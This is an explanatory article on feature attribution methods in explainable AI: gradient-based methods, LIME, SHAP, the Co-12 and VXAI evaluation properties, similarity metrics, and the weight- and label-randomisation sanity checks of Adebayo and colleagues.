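# Sanity checks for feature attribution methods: the Co-12 properties, the tests, and their use in screening

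## Feature attributions and why a convincing picture is not enough

Feature attribution is part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable. A feature attribution method scores each input feature, such as a pixel of a scan, a word of a review or a column of a table, by how much it mattered to one prediction of a trained model. Developers use the scores to debug models, and a doctor might use them to see which part of an image led to a diagnosis. Since users usually see the scores as a coloured picture, researchers long judged the methods by whether the pictures looked right. Sanity checks are stricter tests, each of which examines a property that a usable method should have, such as giving a different answer after the model's weights are scrambled. Failing a check is evidence against a method, but passing one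 does not prove that the method is right. Many writers sort the checks under the twelve "Co-12" properties of a good explanation, which Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) listed in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*.

The predictor, *f*, is the trained model. For a classifier, *f*(*x*) is the score of one chosen class, the target, for the input *x*, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat has one explanation for "dog" and another for "cat". An attribution method takes a predictor, an input and a target and returns one number per feature. Together, these numbers form the attribution map, which much of the literature calls a saliency map or sensitivity map.

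### How the methods arrive at their scores

Even the simplest predictor has more than one reasonable map. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a linear model that forecasts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad w_1 = 1.05,\quad w_2 = 10.$$

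The investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, so the forecast is 105,000 + 10,000 = 115,000 dollars.

The gradient method scores each feature by the partial derivative of the output, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is the change in the output per unit of change in that feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to image classifiers. In a linear predictor the derivative is the weight, so the map is (1.05, 10) and the second investment looks nearly ten times as important as the first. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, which gives (105,000, 10,000) and reverses the order. Both maps are correct, but the gradient is useful for deciding where to invest another dollar, and the product for explaining where the 115,000 came from.

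Deep networks bring a further difficulty, because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the one-variable predictor *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU, the rectified linear unit found in most image networks, turns negative numbers into zero. As *x* goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but it levels off at *x* = 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, although *x* is the only thing that could have moved the output. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input *x*′, the baseline, to the actual input:

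$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. With a baseline of zero, the method gives the investor the same map as gradient times input.

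The choice of baseline affects the attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the predictor *f*(*x*) = *x*₁*x*₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to each feature, but with (1, 0) it assigns all the credit to the second feature, the only one that differs from the baseline.

Six more methods recur in the literature on sanity checks. SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the maps from many noisy copies of the input to remove the speckle that makes raw gradient maps hard to read. Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), changes how the gradient is computed in the backward pass. At every ReLU, it sets the signal to zero if either the unit's input or the gradient arriving from above is negative, so that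 only positive evidence travels back to the pixels. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Das and colleagues, 2016) stops at the last convolutional layer. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse map, which is then enlarged to the size of the image.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from the output score and redistributes it backward layer by layer, giving each unit a share proportional to its contribution to the units above. Ancona and colleagues show that the most common version of LRP gives the same map as gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, so comparing the two methods on such a network will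 show no difference.

The remaining two methods don't need access to the predictor's internals. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) switches words or image patches off at random, records the predictor's outputs, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples closer to the original. The coefficients of that model are the scores. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) uses the Shapley value from game theory. It scores each feature by the average change in output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The number of feature subsets doubles with each additional feature, so SHAP software usually estimates this average from a sample.

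SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Suppose a predictor returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the first feature, which is the smaller number, while the Shapley rule assigns ½ to each. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. The underlying problem, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, is that infinitely many attribution maps fit, because there are as many unknown scores as features and only one prediction to account for. Extra requirements narrow the choice, but a developer with a real network rarely has a correct map to compare against.

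### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Researchers had no ground truth to check feature attributions against, so they judged them by eye. Smilkov and colleagues, who acknowledge this problem, inspected 200 randomly chosen images to see whether the highlights fell on the object and stayed off the background. Nauta and colleagues collected 312 papers from major conferences between 2014 and 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable.

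An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows what can go wrong with that standard. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same images, which marked the snowy background, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

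A map that marks snow and leaves out the animal is faithful, because it agrees with what this predictor actually does, but implausible, because it disagrees with what people already believe about recognizing a wolf. In Co-12, these properties are called correctness (faithfulness) and coherence (plausibility). If a method had outlined the husky's muzzle and ears instead, the picture would have been plausible but false, and the students would have had less reason to withdraw their trust. The false picture would also have won under the visual test used for SmoothGrad, which favored maps that highlight the object.

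The experiment is small, and 12 of the 27 students had thought of snow without help. It also does not establish that LIME is faithful in general. Ribeiro and colleagues could recognise the snow map as correct only because they had chosen the training photographs and watched the classifier's behaviour on 60 others. When a developer meets an odd-looking map in ordinary work, either the predictor or the attribution method may be flawed, and the developer cannot tell which by studying the map. Ancona and colleagues add that this biases people towards methods whose maps match their expectations, over methods that may follow the network more closely.

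### The edge detector

A procedure that involves no predictor can produce a plausible picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several attribution methods' maps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no training data and no information about classes. Its output still looked strikingly like some of the maps, especially those of Guided Backpropagation and of Guided Grad-CAM, the product of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. People expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline, so when a map highlights that outline, they readily take it for the reason behind the answer "bird".

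Edges can get into a map in at least two ways without the predictor having learned to use them. One is multiplying the gradient by the input. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can then produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. Multiplying also means that, if black has the value 0, the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

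The network's architecture can also produce edges in an attribution map. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a small network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform patch of sky, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout, so the gradient is constant. At the border of an object, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. The gradient map therefore shows edges even when the filter's weights are random. The researchers suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many such layers, but they derive it only for one layer.

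If an attribution map resembles the output of an edge detector, there is reason to suspect that it does not reflect the model. The resemblance is not proof, because a well-trained classifier may rely on outlines, and a faithful map would then show them too. Telling the two cases apart requires changing the predictor and checking whether the map changes.

### Rejecting a method by its invariances

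Every attribution method has invariances, meaning changes to the predictor, the data or the input that do not change its output. Adebayo and colleagues base their argument on these invariances. Suppose two predictors have different correct explanations for a given task. If a method returns the same map for both, at least one of the maps is wrong for that task. A sanity check can therefore detect an error without anyone knowing the correct explanations, as long as they are known to differ.

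The edge detector is the extreme case. Its output doesn't depend on the predictor, so it is useless for debugging one. The paper also gives a medical example. Suppose someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, trains a network on them, and gets the same explanations as before. Those explanations cannot reflect the relation between a scan and its diagnosis. The paper tests for these two failures by randomising the network's weights and the training labels.

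Such a rejection applies only to a particular task. A map that does not depend on the learned weights may still carry information about the architecture, and Adebayo and colleagues allow for its use where only the architecture is of interest. Some invariances are desirable. Two networks that compute the same function by different internal routes should receive the same map, a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. Whoever designs a check therefore has to justify why the map should change or stay the same. Much of the later dispute about sanity checks is about whether the correct explanation had to change in the case being tested.

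A method's output can also depend on the predictor's weights without explaining the predictor. For example, a procedure could use the weights to seed a random-number generator and paint the resulting noise over the image, so that the output changed whenever the weights did.

### Measuring whether two maps agree

Real maps seldom stay exactly the same, so a check needs a number for how similar two maps are. Two measures do most of the work. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score by its rank within the map and compares the ranks. With *n* features, no ties, and *d*ᵢ the difference between the two ranks of feature *i*,

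$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The value is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The investor's two maps, (1.05, 10) and (105,000, 10,000), have a correlation of −1.

Researchers compute ρ on either the signed scores or their absolute values, and the two versions can contradict each other. For the maps (4, −3, 2, −1) and (−4, 3, −2, 1), ρ is 1 on absolute values because each feature has the same magnitude in both maps, but −1 on signed values because features that count for the target in one map count against it in the other, and vice versa. Neither version is correct in all settings. In a data set of handwritten digits that are always white on black, the sign of a gradient has a stable meaning. In photographs, as Smilkov and colleagues note, a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background give gradients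 of opposite sign, which is an argument for dropping the sign.

Spearman correlation takes no account of where features lie: shuffle the pixels of both maps in the same way and ρ does not move. The structural similarity index (SSIM), devised to compare a distorted picture with its original, does depend on position. It looks at the two maps *a* and *b* through a small window, computes

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{ab}+C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2},$$

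and averages over all window positions. Here μ is the mean score inside the window, σ² the variance and σ<sub>ab</sub> the covariance of the two maps. The first fraction compares overall level and equals 1 when the means match. The second compares pattern and contrast: it is 1 when the scores rise and fall together by the same amounts, near 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one map rises where the other falls. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable where a map is almost blank.

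SSIM was designed for ordinary pictures, whose brightness is never negative, and it can give misleading scores on signed maps. If *b* is *a* with every sign flipped and the mean in the window is well away from zero, both fractions are close to −1 and their product is close to +1, which indicates near-perfect agreement even though the evidence is completely reversed.

Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise to find out what a low similarity score looks like. The average signed Spearman correlation, absolute Spearman correlation and SSIM were all within 0.001 of zero. Zero is therefore a reasonable baseline for unrelated maps when one of them is noise. It is a less certain baseline for two maps of the same photograph, which may share an outline for reasons unrelated to the predictor. With gradient times input, for instance, every pixel of value 0 scores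 0 whatever the predictor's weights, so two maps of a white digit on a black background agree over most of the image.

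## The Co-12 properties and the checks attached to them

A similarity score between two attribution maps means little until someone has decided whether the maps should agree. Randomizing a model's weights should change the map, while adding slight noise to the input image should leave it nearly unchanged. Each expectation rests on a property that explanations are supposed to have, and Co-12 is one of the longest lists of such properties. Nauta and colleagues compiled it to classify how other researchers evaluate explanations, and it includes no rule for accepting or rejecting a method.

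### How the list came about

Nauta and colleagues drew the twelve properties from earlier writing on what makes an explanation good. That writing often used different words for the same idea, so they merged such terms and tried to keep the overlap between properties small. They then read several hundred papers and noted which properties each one measured, and how.

The review behind the Co-12 properties searched the titles of papers from twelve computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". This returned 606 papers, or 494 after removing workshop papers, tutorials and other companion pieces. Of these, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model, including 312 that introduced a new one. Two reviewers checked 81 of the papers, most of them doubtful cases, and agreed on whether to include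 68 of them, for a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.625.

The review's title search misses papers relevant to sanity checks. Neither *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* nor *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* contains any of the three word stems. Nauta and colleagues discuss the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues in some detail, but they do not list the paper that introduced those tests among the papers that apply them. They acknowledge that their query misses titles that name a specific kind of explanation, such as feature attribution, so their counts of how often researchers used a test are probably too low for attribution research.

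Nauta and colleagues found that a third of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included quantitative measurements, and 22% included a user study. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or about 16 papers. In 73 papers, about four in ten of those with measurements, the researchers measured only one property, often coherence. Over the period, the share of papers with measurements rose slightly and the share with only anecdotal evidence fell, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

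### The twelve properties

Nauta and colleagues meant the Co-12 properties to cover every kind of explanation, including decision trees, typical examples and written sentences, so some of the twelve suit attribution maps better than others. They group six under content, three under presentation and three under the user.

| Group | Property | Question about an attribution map |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Do the scores reflect what the predictor actually does? |
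| Content | Completeness | Do the features marked important suffice to account for the output (output-completeness)? How much of the predictor's inner working does the map describe (reasoning-completeness)? |
| Content | Consistency | Does the same input always receive the same map, even from a second predictor that computes the same function? |
| Content | Continuity | Does a nearly identical input, which the predictor treats alike, receive a similar map? |
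| Content | Contrastivity | Does the map for "dog" differ from the map for "cat"? |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Are the scored features things a person can understand, such as words or parts of an object? |
| Presentation | Compactness | How few features carry the explanation? |
| Presentation | Composition | Do the format and layout make the map easy to read? |
| Presentation | Confidence | Does the map come with a measure of certainty, either its own or the predictor's? |
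| User | Context | Does the map suit this user's needs and expertise? |
| User | Coherence | Does the map agree with background knowledge and common belief? |
| User | Controllability | Can the user correct the map or interact with it? |

Correctness corresponds to "nothing but the truth" in a witness's oath, and completeness to "the whole truth". A map that marks a single relevant pixel may be correct but will hardly account for the whole decision. A map that marks the entire image leaves nothing out, but most of its scores are probably wrong. Attribution methods differ much only in output-completeness, because no attribution map describes the predictor's internal computation. Completeness in the Co-12 sense also differs from the completeness of Integrated Gradients, which is a rule about the sum of the scores. A map can satisfy that rule even if its scores are spread over so many features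 that no small set of them is enough for the decision.

Consistency requires a method to be deterministic and to satisfy implementation invariance, as Sundararajan and colleagues define it. Gradient maps are deterministic by construction. LIME and the usual estimates of SHAP draw random samples, so their maps vary from run to run unless the user fixes the random seed. Nauta and colleagues also report a stronger version of implementation invariance, in which predictors trained from different random seeds should receive the same explanation if they follow the same reasoning path. It is hard to see how anyone could verify this without already having a correct explanation of both predictors.

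Continuity is also conditional. It requires similar maps for two similar inputs only when the predictor responds almost identically to both. Without this condition, a faithful map would fail wherever a small change in the input really does alter the predictor's behaviour. Contrastivity instead requires the maps for different classes to differ. If a photograph shows a dog beside a cat and the method returns the same map for both classes, the user cannot learn from the map why the predictor preferred "dog".

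Covariate complexity and compactness matter when a developer chooses which features to score, for instance when LIME works with image patches instead of single pixels. They have little to do with whether a map is correct.

### Which test measures which property

Nauta and colleagues grouped the automatic evaluations they found into just under thirty tests and marked which properties each test could measure. The table below shows the main tests for attribution maps and how many papers the review lists for each, including papers on other kinds of explanation.

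| Test | Property | Role | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-randomisation test | Correctness | Sanity check | 5 |
| Label-randomisation test | Contrastivity | Sanity check | 3 |
| Comparing maps for different targets | Contrastivity | Sanity check | 6 |
| Implementation invariance | Consistency | Sanity check | 2 |
| Removing one feature and comparing the effect with its score | Correctness | Graded measure | 10 |
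| Deletion test | Correctness; also output-completeness and compactness | Graded measure | 31 |
| Keeping only the marked features | Output-completeness | Graded measure | 16 |
| Stability under slight changes to the input | Continuity | Graded measure | 19 |
| Explaining a transparent predictor | Correctness; also reasoning-completeness | Either | 7 |
| Synthetic data with a known rule | Correctness; also reasoning-completeness and coherence | Either | 18 |
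| Size of the explanation | Compactness | Graded measure | 39 |
| Comparison with human annotations | Coherence | Graded measure | 62 |
| Agreement with other methods | Coherence | Graded measure | 10 |

The review uses the term "sanity check" only for the two randomisation tests. The term also fits two other tests, because the researcher again knows beforehand which result a usable method must give. Nauta and colleagues state that sensitivity to the weights is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. They also recommend repeating the weight randomisation several times, in case two maps resemble each other by chance.

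A deletion test produces a score that is meaningful only relative to other scores, so the review advises comparing it with the score for a random ordering of the features. Tests with a known right answer can serve either as pass/fail checks or as graded measures. A method fails if it gives the highest score to a column that a linear predictor ignores, but researchers usually report how closely the method agrees with the right answer over many inputs.

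The reason for placing weight randomisation under correctness and label randomisation under contrastivity is less obvious. Nauta and colleagues treat contrastivity as discrimination with respect to a label or other target. Shuffling the training labels changes the function that the predictor learns, so on their view a method that returns the same map has failed to discriminate. But such a method has also failed to reflect what the predictor learned, which is the failure weight randomisation is meant to expose, so the label-randomisation test could just as well go under correctness. A score sheet with one line per property is therefore likely to count some weaknesses twice.

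More than sixty papers compared explanations with human annotations, while five randomised the predictor's weights. The title search may have missed some uses of the randomisation tests, but researchers still checked whether explanations agreed with people far more often than whether they depended on the predictor.

Four properties have almost no automatic test that fits an attribution map:

- **Composition:** the only test in the review measures how realistic a generated image or text looks, which has no bearing on attribution scores.
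- **Confidence:** two papers measured it. In one of them, the method attached an uncertainty estimate to its importance scores, and the researchers compared the estimates with the changes in output after masking features.
- **Context:** one test puts a cost on following an explanation's advice, and applies to explanations that recommend a change. The other simulates users. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, declared some features untrustworthy and examined whether explanations would help a simulated user decide which predictions to trust.
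- **Controllability:** two papers measured how much written explanations improved after feedback from users.

The checks for consistency are not much better. Researchers mostly treat determinism as a design choice and do not measure it. One of the two papers on implementation invariance compared scores across predictors with different random initialisations. Such predictors may compute different functions, so their maps may legitimately differ.

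### Matching the output is not correctness

Nauta and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean the agreement between the predictor's output and the output that an explanation implies for the same input. This applies most directly when the explanation is itself a small model, like the linear model that LIME fits around an input. Researchers often report fidelity as the fraction of inputs on which the predictor's decision matches the explanation's. Nauta and colleagues place fidelity under output-completeness and stress that it does not measure correctness, although some authors present it that way.

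For example, suppose a lender's records hold each customer's income twice, in columns *x*₁ and *x*₂. The predictor is *f*(*x*) = *x*₁ and the model meant to explain it is *g*(*x*) = *x*₂. They agree on every customer, so fidelity is perfect. But the gradient map of *f* is (1, 0) and that of *g* is (0, 1), so the explanation attributes the output to a column the predictor never uses. The review cites *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020), which proves much more generally that for any classifier one can construct another that gives the same output on all data instances but has arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps.

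Scores can also add up to the output and still be wrong. For example, a procedure that assigned the investor's whole forecast of 115,000 dollars to the first investment would match the total but explain the forecast incorrectly. Lundberg and Lee require the scores to add up to the output at the input being explained, and call this "local accuracy". The workshop paper *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, by Chen, Subhash and colleagues, treats that requirement as a special case of a general measure of how closely an explanation reproduces the predictor's outputs.

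The terminology makes this distinction easy to miss. Chen and colleagues count this kind of output matching as one form of faithfulness. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation metrics, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) use "fidelity" to cover both correctness and completeness. For surrogate models, which are simple models trained to imitate the predictor, they separate "output faithfulness" from "internal faithfulness". They found 34 publications that measured output faithfulness and only three that examined the surrogate's reasons. A typical internal comparison applies an attribution method to both models and counts how many of the top features they share, so its result is only as trustworthy as that method. When a paper reports high fidelity, readers need to check what the researchers compared.

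### Coherence needs its own score

The usual automatic test of coherence measures how much a map overlaps with a region that people marked in advance, such as the outline of an animal. The snow map of Ribeiro and colleagues is faithful but would score badly on this test. Nauta and colleagues use this case to argue that researchers should evaluate coherence and correctness separately.

Dembinsky and colleagues add that trivial baselines, such as always marking the centre of the image, can score well against human annotations. They also see no reason to assume that a predictor reasons the way human annotators do.

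Comparing one attribution method with another does not establish that either is correct. Nauta and colleagues classify such agreement as coherence, because it shows only that a map matches what established methods lead people to expect. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that the methods may share biases or assumptions. In an extreme case, gradient times input and the most common version of LRP agree perfectly on ReLU networks because they are algebraically equivalent there, so their agreement is no evidence for either.

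Synthetic data can be used to test both coherence and correctness. If a researcher builds images of flowers in which only the colour determines the class, a map that marks the coloured area agrees with the known rule and, presumably, with the predictor. It agrees with the predictor only if the predictor learned the rule, so Nauta and colleagues ask researchers to report the predictor's accuracy, which should ideally be close to perfect. If the predictor found the right class in some other way, the comparison measures only whether the map meets the researcher's expectations.

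### Trade-offs and profiles

Nauta and colleagues think it may be unreasonable to expect one method to do well on all twelve properties. Coherence can conflict with correctness. For example, if a predictor relies on snow, a correct explanation will show this even if it doesn't match what people expect. Completeness can also conflict with compactness, because a map that leaves nothing out tends to mark many features. Which properties to emphasize depends on the application, and Nauta and colleagues accept any compromise that the developer sufficiently justifies. They also relay Bernease Herman's suggestion to first get the content right, especially its correctness and completeness, and only then adapt the explanation to its readers.

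Nauta et al. want reports to give a value for each property, either in a radar chart or in a format like a consumer label. Such a profile shows weaknesses that a single total would hide. They recommend choosing several tests that together cover as many properties as possible. They also hope that explanation methods will one day have to meet minimum standards, as predictors do, but they do not propose what those standards should be.

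Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe another conflict, between faithfulness and stability, in the full-length version of *What Makes a Good Explanation?*. When a predictor's behaviour changes sharply around an input, a faithful explanation may have to change sharply too. They suggest maximising stability subject to a constraint on faithfulness, because requiring all explanations to vary slowly would suppress even the differences that go with a changed prediction. The two goals do not always conflict, since averaging explanations over nearby inputs can improve both when raw gradients are noisier than the predictor they describe.

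### VXAI: seven properties and 41 groups of metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues call their framework VXAI, for evaluating explainable AI. They searched the literature up to January 2025, reviewed 1,459 articles, and kept 362, each of which proposed a new metric or a variant of one. The Co-12 review also covered papers that only applied existing tests. VXAI sorts more than 400 metrics into 41 groups, 25 of which apply to feature attributions.

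They use seven properties instead of twelve: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Parsimony combines compactness with covariate complexity. Coverage means that the method explains every case, and efficiency concerns computing time and the range of predictors a method can handle. They omit controllability, composition, context and confidence, mainly because the first three describe presentation or particular users and because they regard confidence information as an explanation in its own right.

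Several of these choices affect sanity checks. VXAI merges correctness with completeness, on the grounds that a map misrepresents the predictor whether it omits important features or includes irrelevant ones. An example from Subhash and colleagues supports keeping the two separate. A loan applicant needs a list of features without false positives, since acting on a listed feature should change the decision. A scientist studying protein interactions may tolerate false positives, which experts can filter out, but not omissions that would hide a discovery. Neither could learn from a single fidelity score which kind of error to expect.

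VXAI makes contrastivity part of plausibility, because people expect different cases to have different explanations. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to separate whether an explanation convinces people from whether it is true of the predictor. If the predictor uses different evidence for "dog" and "cat", a method that gives both the same map has a technical fault, whether or not a user would notice.

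Dembinsky and colleagues' consistency requirement is only that a method give the same explanation each time it is run on the same predictor and input. They reject the idea that different models should receive the same explanation, because models can reach the same predictions in different ways. This is a strong objection to comparing separately trained networks, but a weaker one to strict implementation invariance, which applies only to predictors that agree on every possible input, not just on the data. In the lender's table, *f* and *g* agree on all customers but would give different outputs for a record whose two income columns differed, so strict implementation invariance allows them different maps.

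VXAI also classifies tests by how deeply they intervene, which Co-12 does not. Its five levels, from least to most intervention, are examining the map alone, observing the predictor, changing the input, altering the predictor, and using specially prepared data or models. Tests on the first three levels evaluate a map in the setting where someone wants to use it. Both randomisation tests alter the predictor, so they help judge the method in general but cannot certify an individual map, such as the one a doctor is looking at.

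### The harmonised list: four properties with formulas

Subhash and colleagues at Harvard started from mathematical definitions. They surveyed five years of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, followed up the references, and found that almost all the formulas measured robustness, faithfulness, complexity or homogeneity. They argue that the precision of these definitions lets them reduce the twelve Co-12 properties to these four. Homogeneity, which is not a separate property in Co-12, means that explanations are equally good for different groups, for example equally faithful for men and women. They criticise Co-12 for leaving out fairness, safety and privacy, which Nauta and colleagues had declared outside their scope.

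The formulas reveal how much a property's name can conceal. Two common measures of robustness consider all inputs *x*′ within a distance *r* of the original input *x*. With *E*(*x*) as the explanation, they are

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|E(x')-E(x)\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\frac{\|E(x')-E(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}.$$

The left-hand measure is the largest change in the explanation, and the right-hand one is the largest change relative to the distance moved. For example, with *r* = 1, suppose attribution method A's scores jump by 0.1 at a distance of 0.001 from the input and then stay constant, while method B's scores change steadily by 2 per unit of distance. The largest change is 0.1 for A and 2 for B, so A looks more robust. The largest change relative to distance is 100 for A and 2 for B, so B looks more robust. If a paper reports only "continuity" or "robustness", readers can't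 tell which measure it used.

Subhash and colleagues also place sensitivity to changes in the predictor under robustness, where small changes in the explanation are usually desirable. The weight-randomisation test also changes the predictor, but there a small change in the map is a failure. The two expectations are compatible if the changes to the predictor differ in kind. An explanation should withstand manipulation that leaves the predictor's behaviour unchanged, but it should change when randomisation destroys everything the predictor has learned. Neither list specifies how much a map should change in cases between these two.

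### Overlap, thresholds and weights

Properties still overlap in the shorter lists. Dembinsky and colleagues designed their seven to be as independent as possible, but nine of their 41 groups contribute to more than one. They concede in the preprint of *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) that the properties "can not always be separated entirely". A deletion test in Co-12 likewise contributes to correctness, output-completeness and compactness, so a single result entered under all three does not provide three independent pieces of evidence.

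Dembinsky and colleagues report that few metrics come with a clear boundary between good and bad scores. Sanity checks have the same problem, because a randomised predictor rarely produces a completely unrelated map, and someone has to decide how much similarity is too much. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing a method with naïve or random explanations, since it is generally known whether a higher or a lower score is better. A method that cannot beat a random map has clearly failed, but beating one is only weak evidence that the method is good.

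Co-12 also assigns no weights to the properties. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest a rough order of priority in the preprint: fidelity first, then consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. They say the order can vary with the application. They justify ranking the properties by pointing out that a useless explanation can excel on individual ones. For example, an explanation that names the same concept for every input is perfectly consistent, continuous and brief.

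The method used to combine the scores can change which attribution method ranks first. If the edge detector scored 0.9 each for consistency, continuity, compactness and coherence but 0 for correctness, and a rough but faithful method scored 0.6 on all five, the edge detector would win on the ordinary average, 0.72 to 0.6. The harmonic mean, which falls to zero as any one score approaches zero, would put the faithful method ahead, 0.6 to 0. Dembinsky and colleagues found both weighted sums and harmonic means among the proposals for combining metrics, but no consensus on which to use.

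## Randomising the model's weights and the training labels

An edge detector scores zero for correctness because it returns the same picture whatever the predictor has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests for this fault in attribution methods. The weight-randomisation test randomises the predictor's weights, which destroys what it has learned. The label-randomisation test randomises the training labels, which destroys their relation to the training images. In both tests, the researcher computes attribution maps for the same inputs before and after randomisation, and a usable method should give clearly different maps.

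### The weight-randomisation test

The usual version, cascading randomisation, works from the output layer down:

1. Compute the trained network's attribution maps for a set of inputs.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, keep every other layer as trained, and compute the maps again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, recompute the maps, and continue until the whole network is random.
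4. Compare the maps from each stage with the original ones.

Independent randomisation replaces the weights of one layer at a time with random values and keeps the other layers as trained, which shows how much a map depends on that layer alone.

The cascade starts at the output because the last layer turns the network's internal features into class scores. If a map stays the same when that layer is randomised, it cannot explain why the network scored one class higher than another.

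Adebayo and colleagues applied the test to Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They divided it into 17 blocks and randomised all the filters, biases and normalisation variables of a block together. They also trained two kinds of small network, one with two convolutional layers and one fully connected. They trained these on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains equally small greyscale pictures of clothing. On MNIST, the convolutional network reached 99.2% accuracy and the fully connected network reached 98.7%. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

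They compared maps using Spearman correlation on both signed and absolute scores. For the photographs, they also used SSIM and compared histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). The HOG comparison divides each map into cells, records the directions in which the scores change within each cell, and correlates the records for the two maps.

### The label-randomisation test

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 3. They then trained a new network with the same architecture on the shuffled data until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. They computed maps for the same test images from this network and from one trained on the true labels.

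The required training accuracy ensures that the second network has fitted the shuffled labels. Unlike a network with random weights, it therefore has learned behaviour to explain, although that behaviour is useless on new data. This means the two tests can give different results. Suppose a method's maps depend only on simple filters in the first layer, and any training on these images produces similar filters, whatever the labels. Randomising the weights would change the maps, but shuffling the labels might not.

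Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test only on the small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, so their Inception v3 results cover only weight randomisation.

### The verdicts of 2018

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Their maps changed as successive layers were randomised from the output downwards, and also when the model was trained on random labels. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially in the label test.

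Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the two methods' maps did not change, no matter how much of the network had its weights randomised. Under label randomisation, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit and could easily have looked plausible to a person.

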